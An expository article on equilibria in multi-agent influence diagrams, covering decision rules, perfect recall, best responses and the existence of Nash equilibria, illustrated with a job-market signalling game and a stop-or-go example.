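# Equilibria in multi-agent influence diagrams: decision rules, best responses and communication

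## How a game is drawn as an influence diagram

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents a game as a graph. In game theory, a game is a situation in which several agents make choices and what one agent gets can depend on what the others do. The nodes of the graph are chance events, decisions and payoffs. The arrows show which nodes depend on which others, and what each agent knows when it chooses. Game theorists mostly look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, and which ones it has, depends partly on who can observe what and who remembers what, and the arrows in a MAID show both.

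The single-agent version came first. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and describes them as a replacement for awkward work with decision trees. Suppose someone chooses what to do on holiday after reading the weather forecast. The diagram has four nodes: the weather, the forecast, the activity and the holidaymaker's satisfaction. An arrow runs from weather to forecast because the forecast depends (imperfectly) on the weather. Another runs from forecast to activity because the holidaymaker reads the forecast before choosing. Satisfaction has arrows from both weather and activity. There is no arrow from weather to activity because the holidaymaker has to choose without knowing what the weather will be.

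Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the diagrams to several agents. By their account, Shachter had seen the possibility by 1986, but the idea was not developed further at the time. The drawing needs only a label on each decision and payoff to show which agent it belongs to. In their opening example, Alice wants a sea view from a patio she may build, and considers poisoning the tree in her neighbour Bob's yard that blocks it. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing. In a journal article of the same title, Koller and Milch (2003) argue that the traditional game tree and payoff matrix obscure much of this kind of structure.

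### Variables and arrows

Formally, a MAID has a set of agents $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ and a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows such that no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Every node is a variable of one of these kinds:

- Chance variables $X$ are moves by nature, such as the weather. Diagrams show them as ovals or circles.
- Decision variables $D$ are the agents' choices, shown as rectangles. $D^i$ is the set of decisions that belong to agent $i$.
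- Utility variables $U$ are payoffs, shown as diamonds, and their values are real numbers. $U^i$ is the set that belongs to agent $i$, whose total payoff is the sum of them.

Each chance or decision variable $V$ has a finite set of possible values, called its domain. The nodes with arrows into $V$ are its parents, $\mathrm{Pa}_V$, and $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for one joint value of the parents. A chance variable $X$ has a conditional probability distribution $\Pr(x\mid \mathrm{pa}_X)$, which gives the probability of each value of $X$ for each joint value of its parents. A utility variable is a fixed function of its parents and has no outgoing arrows. A decision variable has only a domain and parents. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) points out that the definition of a MAID does not specify strategies, because the agents choose them.

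Papers differ on whether a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) includes the probabilities and payoffs as well as the graph. Koller and Milch include them, as do Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use "diagram" for the graph alone and call the graph with its probabilities and payoffs a multi-agent influence *model*. The broader usage is more convenient because the graph alone isn't enough to compute an expected payoff.

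An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that the variable's probabilities, or the payoff, may depend on the parent. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. A message from one agent to another is drawn as a decision by the sender that the receiver observes. When one decision is the parent of another, the later agent sees the action but not the rule or the probabilities the earlier agent used to choose it. This gap in the later agent's knowledge causes much of the difficulty of games with hidden information.

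### The hiring game

Hammond and colleagues illustrate both papers with a job-market game, which they credit to Spence (1973). A worker is either hard-working or lazy, knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went, then hires or rejects them. In their version, an automated system makes the firm's choice. The game here keeps their structure but uses different payoffs, which are only illustrative.

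Let $T$ be the worker's temperament, which is hard-working or lazy with probability 1/2 each. The worker's decision is $D_W$ and the firm's is $D_F$. The worker gets 5 for landing the job. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if the worker is hard-working and by 6 if lazy. The firm gets 2 from hiring a hard worker, −3 from hiring a lazy one and 0 from rejecting.

| Temperament $T$ | Worker's choice $D_W$ | Firm's choice $D_F$ | Worker's payoff $U_W$ | Firm's payoff $U_F$ |
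|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | university | hire | 4 | 2 |
| hard-working | university | reject | −1 | 0 |
| hard-working | no university | hire | 5 | 2 |
| hard-working | no university | reject | 0 | 0 |
| lazy | university | hire | −1 | −3 |
| lazy | university | reject | −6 | 0 |
| lazy | no university | hire | 5 | −3 |
| lazy | no university | reject | 0 | 0 |

A lazy worker can never gain by studying, because getting the degree lowers their utility by more than the job raises it. In the 2023 paper, the degree lowers a lazy worker's utility by only 2, so getting one to appear diligent can be worthwhile.

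The diagram has five nodes and seven arrows. The arrows $T\to D_W$ and $D_W\to D_F$ are observations, and the other five are dependences. $U_W$ has $T$, $D_W$ and $D_F$ as parents, while $U_F$ has only $T$ and $D_F$. There is no arrow $T\to D_F$ because the firm cannot see temperament, and no arrow $D_W\to U_F$ because the firm cares about a degree only as a clue to temperament.

### Decision rules and policies

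A context is one joint value of a decision's parents, that is, one thing the agent may find itself seeing when the time comes to choose. A decision rule $\pi_D$ gives, for each context, a probability distribution over the decision's actions. It is easiest to think of it as a table with one row per context, where each row sums to 1. The worker's contexts are the two temperaments:

| The worker sees | university | no university |
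|---|---|---|
| hard-working | $p_h$ | $1-p_h$ |
| lazy | $p_\ell$ | $1-p_\ell$ |

The firm's contexts are the worker's two possible choices:

| The firm sees | hire | reject |
|---|---|---|
| university | $q_u$ | $1-q_u$ |
| no university | $q_n$ | $1-q_n$ |

A decision rule is deterministic if every entry in its table is 0 or 1. An agent's policy consists of all its decision rules, and a policy profile consists of all the agents' policies. (Koller and Milch call these a "strategy" and a "strategy profile".) Each agent in the hiring game has one decision, so its policy is a single table, and four numbers between 0 and 1 specify the whole profile.

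The decision rule has to fill every row, including rows for contexts that never occur. If $p_h=p_\ell=0$, nobody goes to university, but the firm's policy still contains a probability of hiring a graduate. That row doesn't affect the outcome while the worker sticks to the plan, but it does affect whether the worker would gain by going to university. Some related formalisms define decision rules differently. For example, *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), which deals with agents who are unsure what game they are playing, gives each context its own decision rule.

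Tables grow quickly with the number of parents, because the number of rows is the product of the parents' domain sizes. In an example from Koller and Milch, landowners along both sides of a new road build on their plots in order from north to south. Each owner sees the two buildings immediately to the north and some private information about the land. If each of these three variables has three possible values, an owner's table has 27 rows. The owner chooses among three types of building, so there are $3^{27}$ deterministic rules, more than seven trillion.

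### From a policy profile to expected payoffs

A decision rule has exactly the same form as the conditional distribution of a chance variable. Once every agent has picked its rules, one can therefore treat the decisions as further chance variables, and what remains is a Bayesian network: a directed acyclic graph in which every variable has a probability distribution given its parents. The joint distribution over everything in the game is then the product of all the tables,

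$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x,d,u)=\prod_{V\in X\cup U}\Pr(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\cdot\;\prod_{D}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

The first product belongs to the game and the second to the players. Because the second is a product, each decision gets its own independent randomisation: once the contexts are given, a coin that an agent tosses at one decision has no connection with the coins at any other. Agent $i$'s expected utility is the expected sum of its payoffs under this distribution,

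$$EU^i(\pi)=\sum_{U\in U^i}\;\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_U} U(\mathrm{pa}_U)\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\mathrm{pa}_U),$$

where $U(\mathrm{pa}_U)$ is the payoff when the parents of $U$ take the values $\mathrm{pa}_U$. An agent's aim is to make this number as large as it can by choosing its own policy. It has no control over anyone else's.

In the hiring game the probability of any course of events is a product of three factors, $\tfrac12\,\pi_W(d_W\mid t)\,\pi_F(d_F\mid d_W)$. Write $H_h=p_hq_u+(1-p_h)q_n$ for the chance that a hard worker gets the job, and $H_\ell=p_\ell q_u+(1-p_\ell)q_n$ for the chance that a lazy one does. Then

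$$EU_W=\tfrac12\,(5H_h-p_h)+\tfrac12\,(5H_\ell-6p_\ell),\qquad EU_F=H_h-\tfrac32H_\ell .$$

In one profile, three quarters of hard workers and one quarter of lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires exactly those who went. Then $H_h=3/4$ and $H_\ell=1/4$, which gives the worker $11/8$ and the firm $3/8$. These payoffs alone don't show whether either side is choosing well.

The same network also gives the firm's beliefs. If the firm sees a degree, the probability that the worker is a hard worker is $p_h/(p_h+p_\ell)$, which is 3/4 in this profile. If both types went to university equally often, the probability would be 1/2 and a degree would be no evidence of the worker's type. The firm therefore needs the worker's decision rule as well as the diagram to interpret a degree.

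### Perfect recall

Nothing in the definition of a MAID obliges an agent to remember anything. An agent who makes two decisions sees, at the second, whatever has an arrow into the second and no more. The usual assumption is that agents do not forget, and in a MAID it becomes a condition on the arrows. Agent $i$ has perfect recall if its decisions can stand in an order $D_1,\dots,D_m$ such that

$$\{D_j\}\cup \mathrm{Pa}_{D_j}\subseteq \mathrm{Pa}_{D_k}\qquad\text{whenever } j<k.$$

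Under perfect recall, each decision's parents include all of the agent's earlier decisions and everything the agent saw when making them. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* also uses the name "no forgetting". The condition applies to each agent separately, so the firm in the hiring game can have perfect recall without knowing the worker's temperament, which it never knew. Both players in that game have perfect recall trivially because each moves once.

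The example of Alice and her patio is a better test of perfect recall. Alice first decides whether to poison the tree, with nothing to observe, and later decides whether to build the patio. Perfect recall requires an arrow from the first decision to the second. If a modeller leaves it out, Alice decides about the patio knowing whether a tree doctor has come, but not remembering whether she poisoned the tree.

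Assuming perfect recall can make decision tables very large. Suppose an agent makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and observes one new yes-or-no fact before each. At the tenth decision, it conditions on ten observations and nine past choices, so the table for that decision has $2^{19}$ rows, or 524,288. Removing some of the arrows into a decision makes its table smaller, and may also be more realistic for an agent with limited memory. But games with forgetful agents can lack an equilibrium when each decision rule randomises independently.

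### Diagrams and game trees

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, called the extensive form. Play starts at the root, the tree branches at every chance event and every choice, and the payoffs are at the leaves. An information set groups the nodes that an agent cannot tell apart when it has to choose. Koller and Milch turn a MAID into a tree by ordering all the decisions, and every chance variable that some decision observes, in a way that respects the arrows, then branching on each in turn. Two nodes for the same decision are in the same information set exactly when the decision's parents have the same values at both, so contexts in the diagram become information sets in the tree. Chance variables that no agent observes need no branches, because one can average over them in the payoffs at the leaves.

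Converting a game tree into a MAID takes some outside knowledge. The tree for the hiring game has two nodes for the worker, one for each temperament, and nothing in the tree marks them as the same real-world choice. In the procedure of Hammond and colleagues, the modeller supplies that information, and the nodes merge into a single decision variable. Without it, each information set becomes a separate decision variable, and the resulting MAID is equivalent to the tree but larger than necessary.

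The diagram is usually much smaller than the game tree. In the road example, a MAID with $n$ plots has $n$ chance variables and $n$ decisions, none with more than three parents. With three values per variable, the tree has $3^{2n}$ leaves, or 6,561 for four plots. The diagram also makes independence visible, whereas finding out from the tree that the hiring firm does not care about degrees in themselves requires comparing the firm's payoffs leaf by leaf. A MAID can also represent a long game, provided the game ends. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) converts into a MAID a game in which a team of learners acts step by step for a common reward over a fixed number of steps.

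Trees handle asymmetric games better. If a game stops when the first player quits, that branch of the tree ends, but the MAID still includes a decision for the second player, even though the choice makes no difference once the first has quit. Koller and Milch concede that a naive MAID of such a game can be exponentially larger than the tree. Hammond and colleagues reply that storing the probability tables in tree form avoids this increase in size, though they too grant that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better. The choice between the two forms is one of convenience, because corresponding policy profiles give every agent the same expected utility in both, so an equilibrium in either form is also an equilibrium in the other.

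## What counts as a best response

A policy is a best response if no other policy would give its owner a higher expected utility while the other agents' policies stay as they are. In symbols, $\pi^i$ is a best response to the other agents' policies $\pi^{-i}$ if

$$EU^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\;\ge\;EU^i(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\qquad\text{for every policy }\hat\pi^i\text{ of agent }i.$$

When the other agents' rules are fixed, their decisions behave like chance variables, so finding a best response is a single-agent decision problem under uncertainty. An agent with one decision can solve it by choosing the best action in each context separately. The problem is harder for an agent with several decisions, because the value of one rule can depend on the agent's other rules.

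### One decision

Take a decision $D$ of agent $i$ and hold every other rule fixed, including the agent's own rules elsewhere. Payoffs that are not downstream of $D$ have a constant expected total, $K$. The rule at $D$ enters the probability of each course of events exactly once, as a factor, so expected utility has the form

$$EU^i(\pi)=K+\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_D}\sum_{d}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\,W(d,\mathrm{pa}_D),$$

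$$W(d,\mathrm{pa}_D)=\Pr(\mathrm{pa}_D)\cdot E\big[\text{agent } i\text{'s payoffs downstream of } D\;\big|\;\mathrm{pa}_D,d\big].$$

The weight $W$ is the probability of the context times the agent's expected payoff downstream of $D$ if it then takes action $d$. Neither factor depends on the rule at $D$. The graph has no cycles, so the parents of $D$ cannot be downstream of $D$, and the rule cannot affect the probability of a context. The expected payoff is conditional on both the context and the action, so it doesn't depend on how likely the rule was to choose that action.

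Actions that the current rule never takes have probability zero, so one cannot condition on them. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, avoid this problem by computing the weights as if the agent chose uniformly at random at $D$. *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) uses the same rearrangement for ordinary influence diagrams, with the weight written as a factor $\mu$ of the action and its parents.

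Each row of the rule's table must sum to 1, but no constraint links the rows, so the agent can maximise each row's contribution separately. A row contributes an average of its context's weights, which cannot exceed the largest weight. The rule is therefore optimal exactly when, in every context of positive probability, it puts all its probability on actions with the largest weight. If several actions tie, any division of the probability among them is equally good. Hammond and colleagues (2023) allow for this indifference by modelling an agent's choice of rule as a relation, which may permit several rules, instead of a function with one output.

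Koller and Milch state the optimality condition only for contexts of positive probability. Detwarasiti and Shachter, who credit their version to Nilsson and Lauritzen, state it for all contexts. The two versions agree because every weight is zero in a context of probability zero, so all actions tie at zero and any row is optimal.

### The firm and the worker

In the hiring game, suppose that hard workers always go to university and lazy ones go with probability $y$. Half of all workers are hard-working, and the firm gets 2 from hiring one of them and −3 from hiring a lazy one, so the weight of hiring in the context "university" is

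$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\,y\cdot(-3)=1-1.5y,$$

and the weight of rejecting is 0. The firm should therefore hire graduates when $y$ is below 2/3. Someone without a degree is certainly lazy, so hiring in that context has weight $-1.5(1-y)$, and the firm should reject whenever the context can arise at all.

| Share $y$ of lazy workers who go | Best probability of hiring a graduate | Best probability of hiring a non-graduate |
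|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| exactly 2/3 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| above 2/3 but below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |

At $y=2/3$, a graduate is hard-working with probability 3/5, so the possible gain of 2 and the possible loss of 3 balance in expectation. At $y=1$, everyone has a degree, so the firm's rule for non-graduates doesn't affect its payoff.

The same method works for the worker. If the firm hires graduates with probability $q_u$ and non-graduates with probability $q_n$, a degree raises the worker's expected benefit from the job by $5(q_u-q_n)$. A hard worker should go to university if this exceeds 1, the cost of the degree for a hard worker. A lazy worker would need it to exceed 6, which is impossible because it is at most 5.

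In the earlier profile, three quarters of hard workers and one quarter of lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires exactly the graduates. The firm's weights for hiring are $3/8$ in the context "university" and $-7/8$ in the context "no university", so its policy is a best response. The worker's policy is not a best response, because it gives the worker $11/8$, whereas sending every hard worker and no lazy ones would give 2.

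An agent's best response can depend on a fact it doesn't care about if other agents act on that fact. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) gives an example in which a film star and a robot choose at the same time between two restaurants. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. The star can ignore the sign if the robot does, but if the robot always goes to the restaurant with the prettier sign, the star's best response is to go to the other one.

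### Several decisions

An agent with several decisions chooses several tables at once, and their entries multiply. Suppose an agent first decides whether to stop or go. Stopping ends the matter with a payoff of 0. After going, the agent chooses +1 or −1 and receives that number. The diagram has an arrow from the first decision to the second, so the agent has perfect recall. If $g$ is the probability of going, and $r$ the probability of choosing +1 after going, then

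$$EU=g\,\big(r-(1-r)\big)=g(2r-1).$$

This is a straight-line function of either $g$ or $r$ when the other is fixed, but it isn't linear in the two together. The policy "stop, then −1" ($g=0,r=0$) gives 0 and "go, then +1" ($g=1,r=1$) gives 1, but the policy halfway between them ($g=r=\tfrac12$) gives 0, not $\tfrac12$.

The same holds in any MAID. Expected utility is a sum of products in which each decision's rule appears once, so it is linear in each rule separately (multilinear) but generally not in all of an agent's rules jointly.

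Multilinearity guarantees that the agent has a deterministic best response. We can take any policy and go through the agent's decisions one at a time, keeping the other rules fixed and replacing the current rule with a deterministic one that picks an action of largest weight in every context. No step lowers expected utility, because each new rule is optimal given the others. The resulting deterministic policy is at least as good as the original. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is the best, and no randomised policy can beat it.

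This argument does not rely on memory. Detwarasiti and Shachter prove the corresponding result for teams whose members cannot share everything they know, treating the team as one individual with imperfect recall. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) likewise restricts the search in an influence diagram to deterministic rules, without reducing the achievable expected utility. An agent can still have reasons to randomise, but these depend on how other agents would respond, and a best response takes their policies as given.

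Absent-minded agents, who cannot tell whether they have already made a choice, are the exception. Such an agent may apply the same rule twice in one play of the game, so its expected utility can contain a term like $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the actions. That term is 0 under either deterministic rule and reaches $1/4$ when the agent tosses a fair coin.

### When no single change helps

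Improving one rule at a time until no further improvement is possible may not lead to a best response. In the stop-or-go problem, suppose the agent starts with "stop, then −1". Changing only the first choice to "go" lowers the payoff from 0 to −1, and changing only the second to +1 makes no difference because the agent never reaches it. Changing both raises the payoff to 1. Small changes to both rules don't help either, since expected utility stays at or below 0 until the probability $r$ of choosing +1 passes $\tfrac12$.

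Detwarasiti and Shachter call a set of rules $k$-stable if no change to any $k$ of them raises expected utility, so "stop, then −1" is 1-stable but not 2-stable. They describe a procedure that keeps re-optimising groups of rules until none changes. They point out that with groups of one it guarantees only 1-stability, and in that case it would halt immediately if started from "stop, then −1". They also prove that if only one set of rules is 1-stable, it must be optimal. This doesn't apply here, because stopping is 1-stable with any $r$ up to $\tfrac12$, and so is "go, then +1".

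A single-decision equilibrium is a policy profile in which no agent can gain by changing only one decision rule. Game theorists call it an agent-form equilibrium because it treats each decision as if a separate agent made it. Every Nash equilibrium is a single-decision equilibrium, but the stop-or-go problem shows the converse is false. Papers on MAIDs do not always distinguish the two. Koller and Milch define a Nash equilibrium by changes to an agent's whole policy, whereas the definition in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* tests each decision rule separately and would admit "stop, then −1".

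In their 2001 paper, Koller and Milch also present a lemma that if a single agent has perfect recall and each of its rules is optimal given the others, its policy is optimal. The stop-or-go problem is a counterexample to the lemma as they worded it. Their proof assumes that a later rule that is optimal given one earlier rule remains optimal when the earlier rule changes. But choosing −1 is optimal when the agent stops, only because the choice then never comes up, and it is not optimal when the agent goes. Their algorithm avoids choosing −1 here because it starts from rules that give every action positive probability and optimises later decisions first. The agent would therefore settle on +1 while there was still some chance of going.

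Part of the trouble comes from describing a policy by separate tables. For agents with perfect recall, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, instead use a realisation plan, which assigns each of the agent's possible sequences of moves the product of the agent's own probabilities along it. In their example, Alice makes a certain first move with probability 0.1 and, after seeing a particular reply, makes a certain second move with probability 0.6, so the plan assigns that sequence 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

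In the stop-or-go problem, a realisation plan consists of three numbers that sum to 1, for "stop", "go, +1" and "go, −1". Expected utility is the number for "go, +1" minus the number for "go, −1", which is linear in the whole plan. The policies "stop, then −1" and "stop, then +1" correspond to the same plan, and moving any probability from "stop" to "go, +1" raises expected utility. Blum and colleagues note that, in general, many policies can correspond to one realisation plan when some of the probabilities are zero.

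### Optimality in every context

Another remedy is to require each rule to be optimal in every context, whether or not the current policy leads there. Once the agent has gone, +1 is better than −1, so the second rule has to give +1. Going is then worth 1 and stopping 0, so the first rule has to give "go". In *Advanced Microeconomics*, Wiese applies a similar requirement to decision trees with a single decision-maker, calling a strategy subtree-perfect if it is best in the subtree that begins at each decision node. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) builds the requirement into its solution of an influence diagram, where the rule gives the best action in each context, assuming the agent will act rationally at every later decision.

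Under perfect recall, a policy that meets this requirement is a best response. We can turn any other policy into this one by replacing its decision rules one at a time, from last to first. Each new rule is at least as good as the one it replaces in every context, so expected utility never falls.

This argument requires perfect recall, which means that a context includes everything the agent has seen and done. What the agent should expect in that context then does not depend on how likely its own earlier rules made it. One can therefore evaluate a context that the policy never reaches by supposing that the agent had reached it. Contexts that the agent could not reach under any policy, given how the others play, do not affect its expected utility.

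It also gives a way to compute a best response. Let $D_1,\dots,D_m$ be the agent's decisions in order, let $o_k$ be what it newly observes before $D_k$, and let $z$ stand for everything it never observes. Then

$$\max_{\pi^i}EU^i=\sum_{o_1}\max_{d_1}\sum_{o_2}\max_{d_2}\cdots\sum_{o_m}\max_{d_m}\sum_{z}P\cdot U^i,$$

where $P$ is the product of the chance tables and the other agents' rules, and $U^i$ is the agent's total payoff. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* calls the single-agent version the sum-max-sum rule. One works from the inside out, so the agent's last choice comes first. The maximum over $d_2$ has to be found for every value of $d_1$, including values that the agent will turn out not to choose, so a bad plan after "go" cannot survive.

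Without perfect recall, an agent's decision rules can each be optimal in every context without together being a best response. Suppose two managers at a firm each choose between an old supplier and a new one, and neither sees the other's choice. The firm gets 2 if both choose the new supplier, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if they differ. Treated as one agent with two decisions, the firm lacks perfect recall, because it does not know its first choice when it makes the second. If both managers choose the old supplier, each rule is optimal given the other, and every decision context is reached. But the firm would get 2 instead of 1 if both switched.

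A different difficulty arises when other agents' choices keep a context from being reached. If nobody goes to university, the formula for the chance that a graduate is hard-working becomes $0/0$. Hiring is optimal if that chance is at least 3/5, but the policies don't determine whether it is. Hammond and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that agents' rules can be arbitrarily bad in such contexts. They adapt to MAIDs the game theorist Reinhard Selten's idea of letting every agent make mistakes with small probabilities that then shrink to zero. The firm's best decision can depend on who makes the mistakes. If hard and lazy workers go to university by accident equally often, a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2 and the firm should reject. If such accidents are much more common among hard workers, it should hire.

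The firm's choice about whether to hire graduates matters to the worker even if nobody goes to university. If the firm rejects non-graduates and would hire a graduate with probability above 1/5, a hard worker gains by going.

### Choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

A best response is a choice of complete rules before play. For a single decision, an agent that waited to see its context before choosing would have the same best actions in every context that can arise. An agent choosing in advance compares the weights $W$, which are the expected payoffs given the context multiplied by the probability of that context. This probability is the same for every action, so comparing the expected payoffs alone gives the same ranking.

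If one third of lazy workers go to university in the hiring game, a firm that sees a graduate expects to gain 0.75 by hiring. The chance of meeting a graduate is 2/3, so before play begins the decision to hire graduates is worth 0.5. Both values are positive, so the firm hires graduates whether it decides before play or after seeing one. The comparison holds the worker's policy fixed, so a firm that chooses in advance is not announcing a rule to influence the worker.

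For agents with perfect recall, the two approaches differ only in contexts that the advance plan never reaches. An agent that planned "stop, then −1" but got past the first decision anyway would choose +1.

Forgetting can produce a sharper conflict. Kline's *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* builds on a finding by Piccione and Rubinstein that a forgetful agent's optimal strategy can differ from a time-consistent one, which the agent would not want to revise along the way. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and can then quit for a payoff of 1 or continue. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and must then name the face that came up. The payoff is 2 for a right answer and -4 for a wrong one. One optimal policy is to continue after heads, quit after tails, and say "heads" if asked, which has an expected payoff of 1.5.

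Now suppose the coin lands tails. The agent would like to continue and say "tails", for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and it would abandon the original policy if it could rely on itself to give the new answer later. But a policy that continues after both faces and always says "tails" has an expected payoff of −1, because it gives the wrong answer whenever the coin lands heads. The original policy still passes the single-decision test, because continuing after tails without changing the later answer would give a payoff of −4. To get the payoff of 2, the agent would have to change two rules at once, and the later rule also applies when the coin lands heads.

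## Nash equilibrium and why it exists when agents remember

A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. No agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, even if it changes all its decision rules at once, but two agents might both gain by changing their policies together. The definition also doesn't cover how the agents arrive at these policies.

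### Equilibria of the hiring game

In the hiring game, the job is worth 5 to the worker, and a degree costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 6. The firm gains 2 by hiring a hard worker and loses 3 by hiring a lazy one. Lazy workers never go to university in equilibrium, because the degree costs them more than the job is worth. If hard workers go with probability $x$, the weight of hiring someone without a degree is therefore

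$$\tfrac12(1-x)\cdot 2-\tfrac12\cdot 3=-\tfrac12-x,$$

which is negative for every $x$. The firm rejects all non-graduates.

That leaves only $x$ and the probability $q$ of hiring a graduate. If $x$ is above 0, every graduate is hard-working, so the firm hires them all. A degree then gains a hard worker 5 − 1 = 4, so all hard workers go and $x=1$. If $x=0$, the firm never meets a graduate and any $q$ is optimal for it. Hard workers are content to stay away only if $5q\le 1$. The game therefore has these equilibria and no others:

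- Hard workers go to university, lazy ones do not, and the firm hires exactly the graduates. The worker's expected payoff is 2 and the firm's is 1.
- Nobody goes to university and the firm hires nobody, but it would hire a graduate with some probability of at most 1/5. Both expected payoffs are 0.

The equilibria without graduates depend on the row of the firm's table for graduates, which is never used. Nash equilibrium doesn't require the firm to hire a graduate in that row, though one could argue that it should, since only a hard worker could have a reason to get a degree. Refinements of Nash equilibrium do restrict the firm's choices in unused rows.

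If we remove the arrow $D_W\to D_F$, the firm cannot see whether the worker went to university. A degree then costs something but doesn't affect the chance of a job, so nobody gets one. Hiring a worker at random is worth ½ · 2 − ½ · 3 = −½ to the firm on average, so it hires nobody. This is the only equilibrium. Putting the arrow back adds the equilibrium in which hard workers go to university, but the outcome with no degrees and no hiring remains possible, since the firm can still ignore degrees.

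The payoffs matter as much as the arrows. In the version that Hammond and colleagues use in their 2023 paper, a degree costs a lazy worker only 2. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker, −2 from hiring a lazy one and −1 from rejecting a hard one. Neither of the outcomes above is an equilibrium there. If the firm hired only graduates, lazy workers would study too, and if nobody studied, the firm would rather hire everyone than no one. The paper lists these equilibria instead:

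| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | all non-graduates (any probability for graduates) | 5 |
| hard workers with probability 1/2, no lazy ones | all graduates, and non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| everybody | all graduates (non-graduates with probability at most 3/5) | 3.5 |

In the middle row, both sides randomise. A hard worker gets 4 either way, since 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 5 · 4/5 = 4 without one. A non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3, so the firm's expected payoff is −1/3 whether it hires or rejects. Neither side gains by randomising, but each side's probabilities make the other willing to randomise.

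A game with several equilibria can also give several predictions. Hammond and colleagues give the expected payoff of a worker who is known to have gone to university as the set {3.5, 4}, with one value for each equilibrium in which any worker goes.

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no deterministic equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other side. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. A general existence theorem therefore has to allow agents to randomise.

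### From the diagram to a table of payoffs

Every MAID with finite domains and perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in decision rules. To prove this, one first finds an equilibrium in a different kind of policy and then converts it into decision rules.

The first step is to convert the diagram into a game tree. The tree is finite when the domains are finite, and agents with perfect recall in the diagram also have it in the tree. Hammond and colleagues (2021) prove that the conversion preserves equilibria, so it is enough to find an equilibrium of the tree. The tree has no information set for a context that could never arise, so the decision rule's row for that context can contain anything.

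Next, we list each agent's deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. Under a mixed policy, the agent draws one policy from this list at random before play begins and follows it to the end. In the hiring game, the worker and the firm have four deterministic policies each. The table gives the worker's expected payoff first and the firm's second.

| Who goes to university | Firm hires everyone | Graduates only | Non-graduates only | Nobody |
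|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard workers only | 4.5, −0.5 | **2, 1** | 2, −1.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| nobody | 5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 5, −0.5 | **0, 0** |
| everybody | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | −3.5, 0 | −3.5, 0 |
| lazy workers only | 2, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 1 | −3, 0 |

In this form, the worker picks a row, the firm picks a column, and the order of events no longer appears. A cell is an equilibrium if the worker's payoff is the highest in its column and the firm's is the highest in its row. Only the cells in bold meet both conditions. Combining policies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. For example, if hard workers study but the firm hires nobody, the worker's expected payoff is −0.5 and both sides would want to change their policies.

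John Nash proved that every finite table of this kind, with any number of agents, has at least one equilibrium in mixed policies.

### The fixed-point argument

One proof of Nash's theorem uses a result by Shizuo Kakutani. Let $M$ be the set of all profiles of mixed policies. For each profile $\mu$, let $B(\mu)$ be the set of profiles in which every agent plays a best response to what the others do in $\mu$. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set of best responses, $\mu\in B(\mu)$, which is called a fixed point of $B$. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under the following conditions:

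- $M$ is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
- $B(\mu)$ is non-empty and convex for every $\mu$.
- $B$ has a closed graph: if profiles $\mu_k$ converge to $\mu$, and best responses $\nu_k\in B(\mu_k)$ converge to $\nu$, then $\nu\in B(\mu)$.

Mixed policies meet all of these conditions. A mixed policy is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each deterministic policy, and the set of such lists is closed, bounded and convex. Expected utility is continuous on this set, so it has a maximum and every agent has a best response. Expected utility is also linear in the agent's own mixed policy, because it is the probability-weighted average of the deterministic policies' expected utilities. Any weighted average of two best responses is therefore also a best response,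 which makes $B(\mu)$ convex. Finally, the inequality that defines a best response still holds in the limit because expected utility is continuous.

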